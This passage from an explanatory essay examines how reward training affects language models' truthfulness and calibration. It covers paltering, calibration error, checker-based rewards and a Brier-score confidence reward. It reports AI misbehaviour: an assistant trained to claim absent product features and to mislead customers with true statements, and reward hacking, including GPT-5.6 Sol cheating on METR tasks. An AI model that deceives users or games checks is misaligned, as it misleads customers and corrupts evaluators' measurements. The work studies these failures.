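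- **The index can rise without any loss of regard for the truth.** Suppose a model's degrees of belief are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a feature whenever its belief is above 0.5. Its index is 0.13. If it starts to claim every feature it believes in to a degree above 0.1, the index rises to 0.48, although its beliefs still completely determine its claims. Such a model is reckless, but it isn't indifferent.
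- **The answer about belief is also an output.** Training rewarded replies to customers and never rewarded answers to multiple-choice questions. The two could therefore come apart simply because training changed one habit and left the other alone. To show that the choice of "1" or "2" reflects a belief, the researchers would need to find the internal pattern behind it and test whether the model uses it when talking to customers.

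Even so, "uncommitted" is probably the better description, and the model seems to have become much like the clerk who stopped voicing his opinion. The right answer was in the prompt, and the model had read the table fairly well before training, so recklessness alone can't easily explain why it claimed 68 per cent of the features that the table listed as absent. Training taught it to report something other than the fact it was given. But because the model didn't have to remember that fact, the experiment shows little about what reward training does to beliefs stored in a model's parameters, such as its belief about Australia's capital.

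An assistant can also mislead with true statements, which is called *paltering*. For example, an assistant selling a risky fund might mention only its strong past returns. In the shopping experiment, paltering became 58 percentage points more common after training. It was also associated with a larger loss, 0.89 after training compared with 0.49 before, on a scale where a perfect purchase is worth 1 and an unsuitable one −1. These figures are less reliable than those for plain false claims, because a second language model decided what counted as paltering, and people given the same task agreed with one another only slightly.

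The remedy in *RLHS* is to ask for the rating later. The simulated customer rated the conversation after learning whether the product it had bought met its requirement. Assistants trained on these ratings admitted when no product was suitable, and both satisfaction and the real value of the purchases increased. Yudkowsky had this kind of correction in mind when he wrote that reality "hits back", but it works only for falsehoods that lead to a disappointment the customer can notice.

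### Confidence after reward training

Pretraining encourages calibration because its loss is a proper scoring rule, but reward training removes this incentive. If one answer has a 60 per cent chance of earning a reward and the only alternative has a 40 per cent chance, the model maximizes its expected reward by always giving the first answer. How often the model gives an answer then no longer indicates how likely that answer is to be right.

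GPT-4, released in 2023, was less well calibrated after reward training, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that training after pretraining improved its factual accuracy. A model's answers can therefore become more accurate while its confidence becomes a less reliable guide to whether they are correct.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B. The pretrained version was well calibrated, and so was a version further trained to imitate sample answers, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. The version then trained with DPO was significantly worse calibrated. The three versions differ only in their training, and calibration worsened at the step where the loss stopped being proper.

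People can also ask a model to state its confidence in words. Researchers measure the accuracy of these statements with the *expected calibration error*. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct answers in each group, and average the gaps. If a model's stated confidence is always 90 per cent and 60 per cent of its answers are correct, its expected calibration error is 0.30.

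*Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports calibration errors between 0.27 and 0.62 for GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano when they labelled texts for qualities such as humour and emotional tone. These errors are large for fairly recent models, but the right labels are partly a matter of opinion, and nobody outside OpenAI can test the same models before reward training. A simple correction based on 1,000 labelled examples reduced the errors to 0.03 or less, so the stated confidence was wrong in a predictable way.

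Correcting a finished model's confidence in this way doesn't improve its answers. Someone who answers every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin, and always says she is 50 per cent sure, is perfectly calibrated but right only about half the time. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes another such correction, warns that users may come to trust answers that are still wrong.

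### Rewards from automatic checkers

For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a program. The program may compare the model's answer with a known correct one, run the model's code on *unit tests* (inputs for which the right output is known), or check that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic. The model typically gets a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.

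This kind of error tracks falsehood much more closely than a rater's disapproval does, because a persuasive explanation can't make a wrong number match the right one. Wen and colleagues compared the two directly by also training models on actual correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement. The share of correct answers then rose, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

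But a checker only detects the errors that its designers prepared for. Suppose a program should find the largest number in a list, and the tests are the lists [1, 2, 3] and [4, 7]. A program that returns the last number passes both. It earns the full reward every time, so the reward gives training no signal to correct it, however often the tests are repeated. Adding the list [5, 2] would expose the mistake. Checkers can also reject correct answers. A checker that requires an exact match with "United States" gives no reward for "USA".

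A model that finds such gaps can score well without doing the task. During training, undetected cheating always counts as success, but evaluators who detect cheating have to decide how to count it. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found that its score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it treated attempts in which the model had cheated. For example, a model might complete 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheat on 20 and fail the other 30. Its success rate would be 70 per cent if cheating counts as success, 50 per cent if it counts as failure, and about 63 per cent if the evaluators leave out the tasks on which it cheated.

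A correct answer can also come from bad reasoning. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right. A checker that looks only at the answer would reward this method too. The same method turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong, and it fails for nearly all other fractions of this kind. Training on many different fractions would therefore remove it, just as varied decisions expose false beliefs about predators. Bad reasoning lasts longest when the questions are similar or a guess is often right, as on a test with only two options per question.

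Formal proofs avoid this problem because the checker examines every step. The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from what somebody meant to prove, which the checker can't detect.

Many questions have answers that no program can check, such as what caused a war, whether a friend would forgive an insult, or what the economy will be like in thirty years. Developers hope that good habits learned on checkable questions will carry over to these. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B with right-or-wrong rewards on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 39.7 to 63.0 per cent, but its average accuracy on six other tests hardly changed, from 53.3 to 53.9 per cent. A larger model trained on many subjects might well transfer more. All six tests had known answers,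 so the experiment couldn't measure transfer to questions that nobody can check.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing, just as right-or-wrong tests do. Damani and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of a checker while giving the model a reason to report its uncertainty. The model reasons about the question, gives an answer, and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is

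*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The squared term is the *Brier score*, another proper scoring rule. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.8 earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, while a wrong answer with the same confidence loses 0.64.

If the answer's true chance of being correct is *p*, the expected reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when *q* = *p*, so the model does best to state its confidence accurately. The expected reward is then *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be correct. Even when *p* is small, a guess has a positive expected reward if the model states its low confidence accurately.

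Other proper scoring rules can give a model a higher reward for an answer it knows to be wrong than for its best answer. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an answer that has a 50 per cent chance of being right, stated with 50 per cent confidence, has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. An answer the model knows to be wrong, stated with a confidence of 0, earns exactly 0, which is better whenever the model's best answer has less than about a 65 per cent chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that this problem can't arise with a suitably scaled score whose penalty is limited.

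They compared the two rewards on the same model and questions:

| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward that includes confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong 37 per cent of the time on familiar questions and 46 per cent on the other tests. Its calibration errors were the same, as they would be if it gave every answer 100 per cent confidence. Including confidence in the reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the calibration error on mathematical problems was 0.10 with confidence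 in the reward and 0.26 with the right-or-wrong reward.

Simply asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence did much less, reducing its error on familiar questions only from 0.37 to 0.34.

This is an impressive result for such a small change to the reward, but calibration improved only partially on unfamiliar questions. An error of 0.21 means the model's confidence was still off by about 21 percentage points on average. The model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be true. The experiments also used only one small model.

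The method needs a checker during training, so it can't directly teach accurate confidence about questions without one. The model learns to predict whether its answer will match the checker's. If the list of known answers gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, the highest reward would go to a model that answered "Sydney" and expressed certainty.
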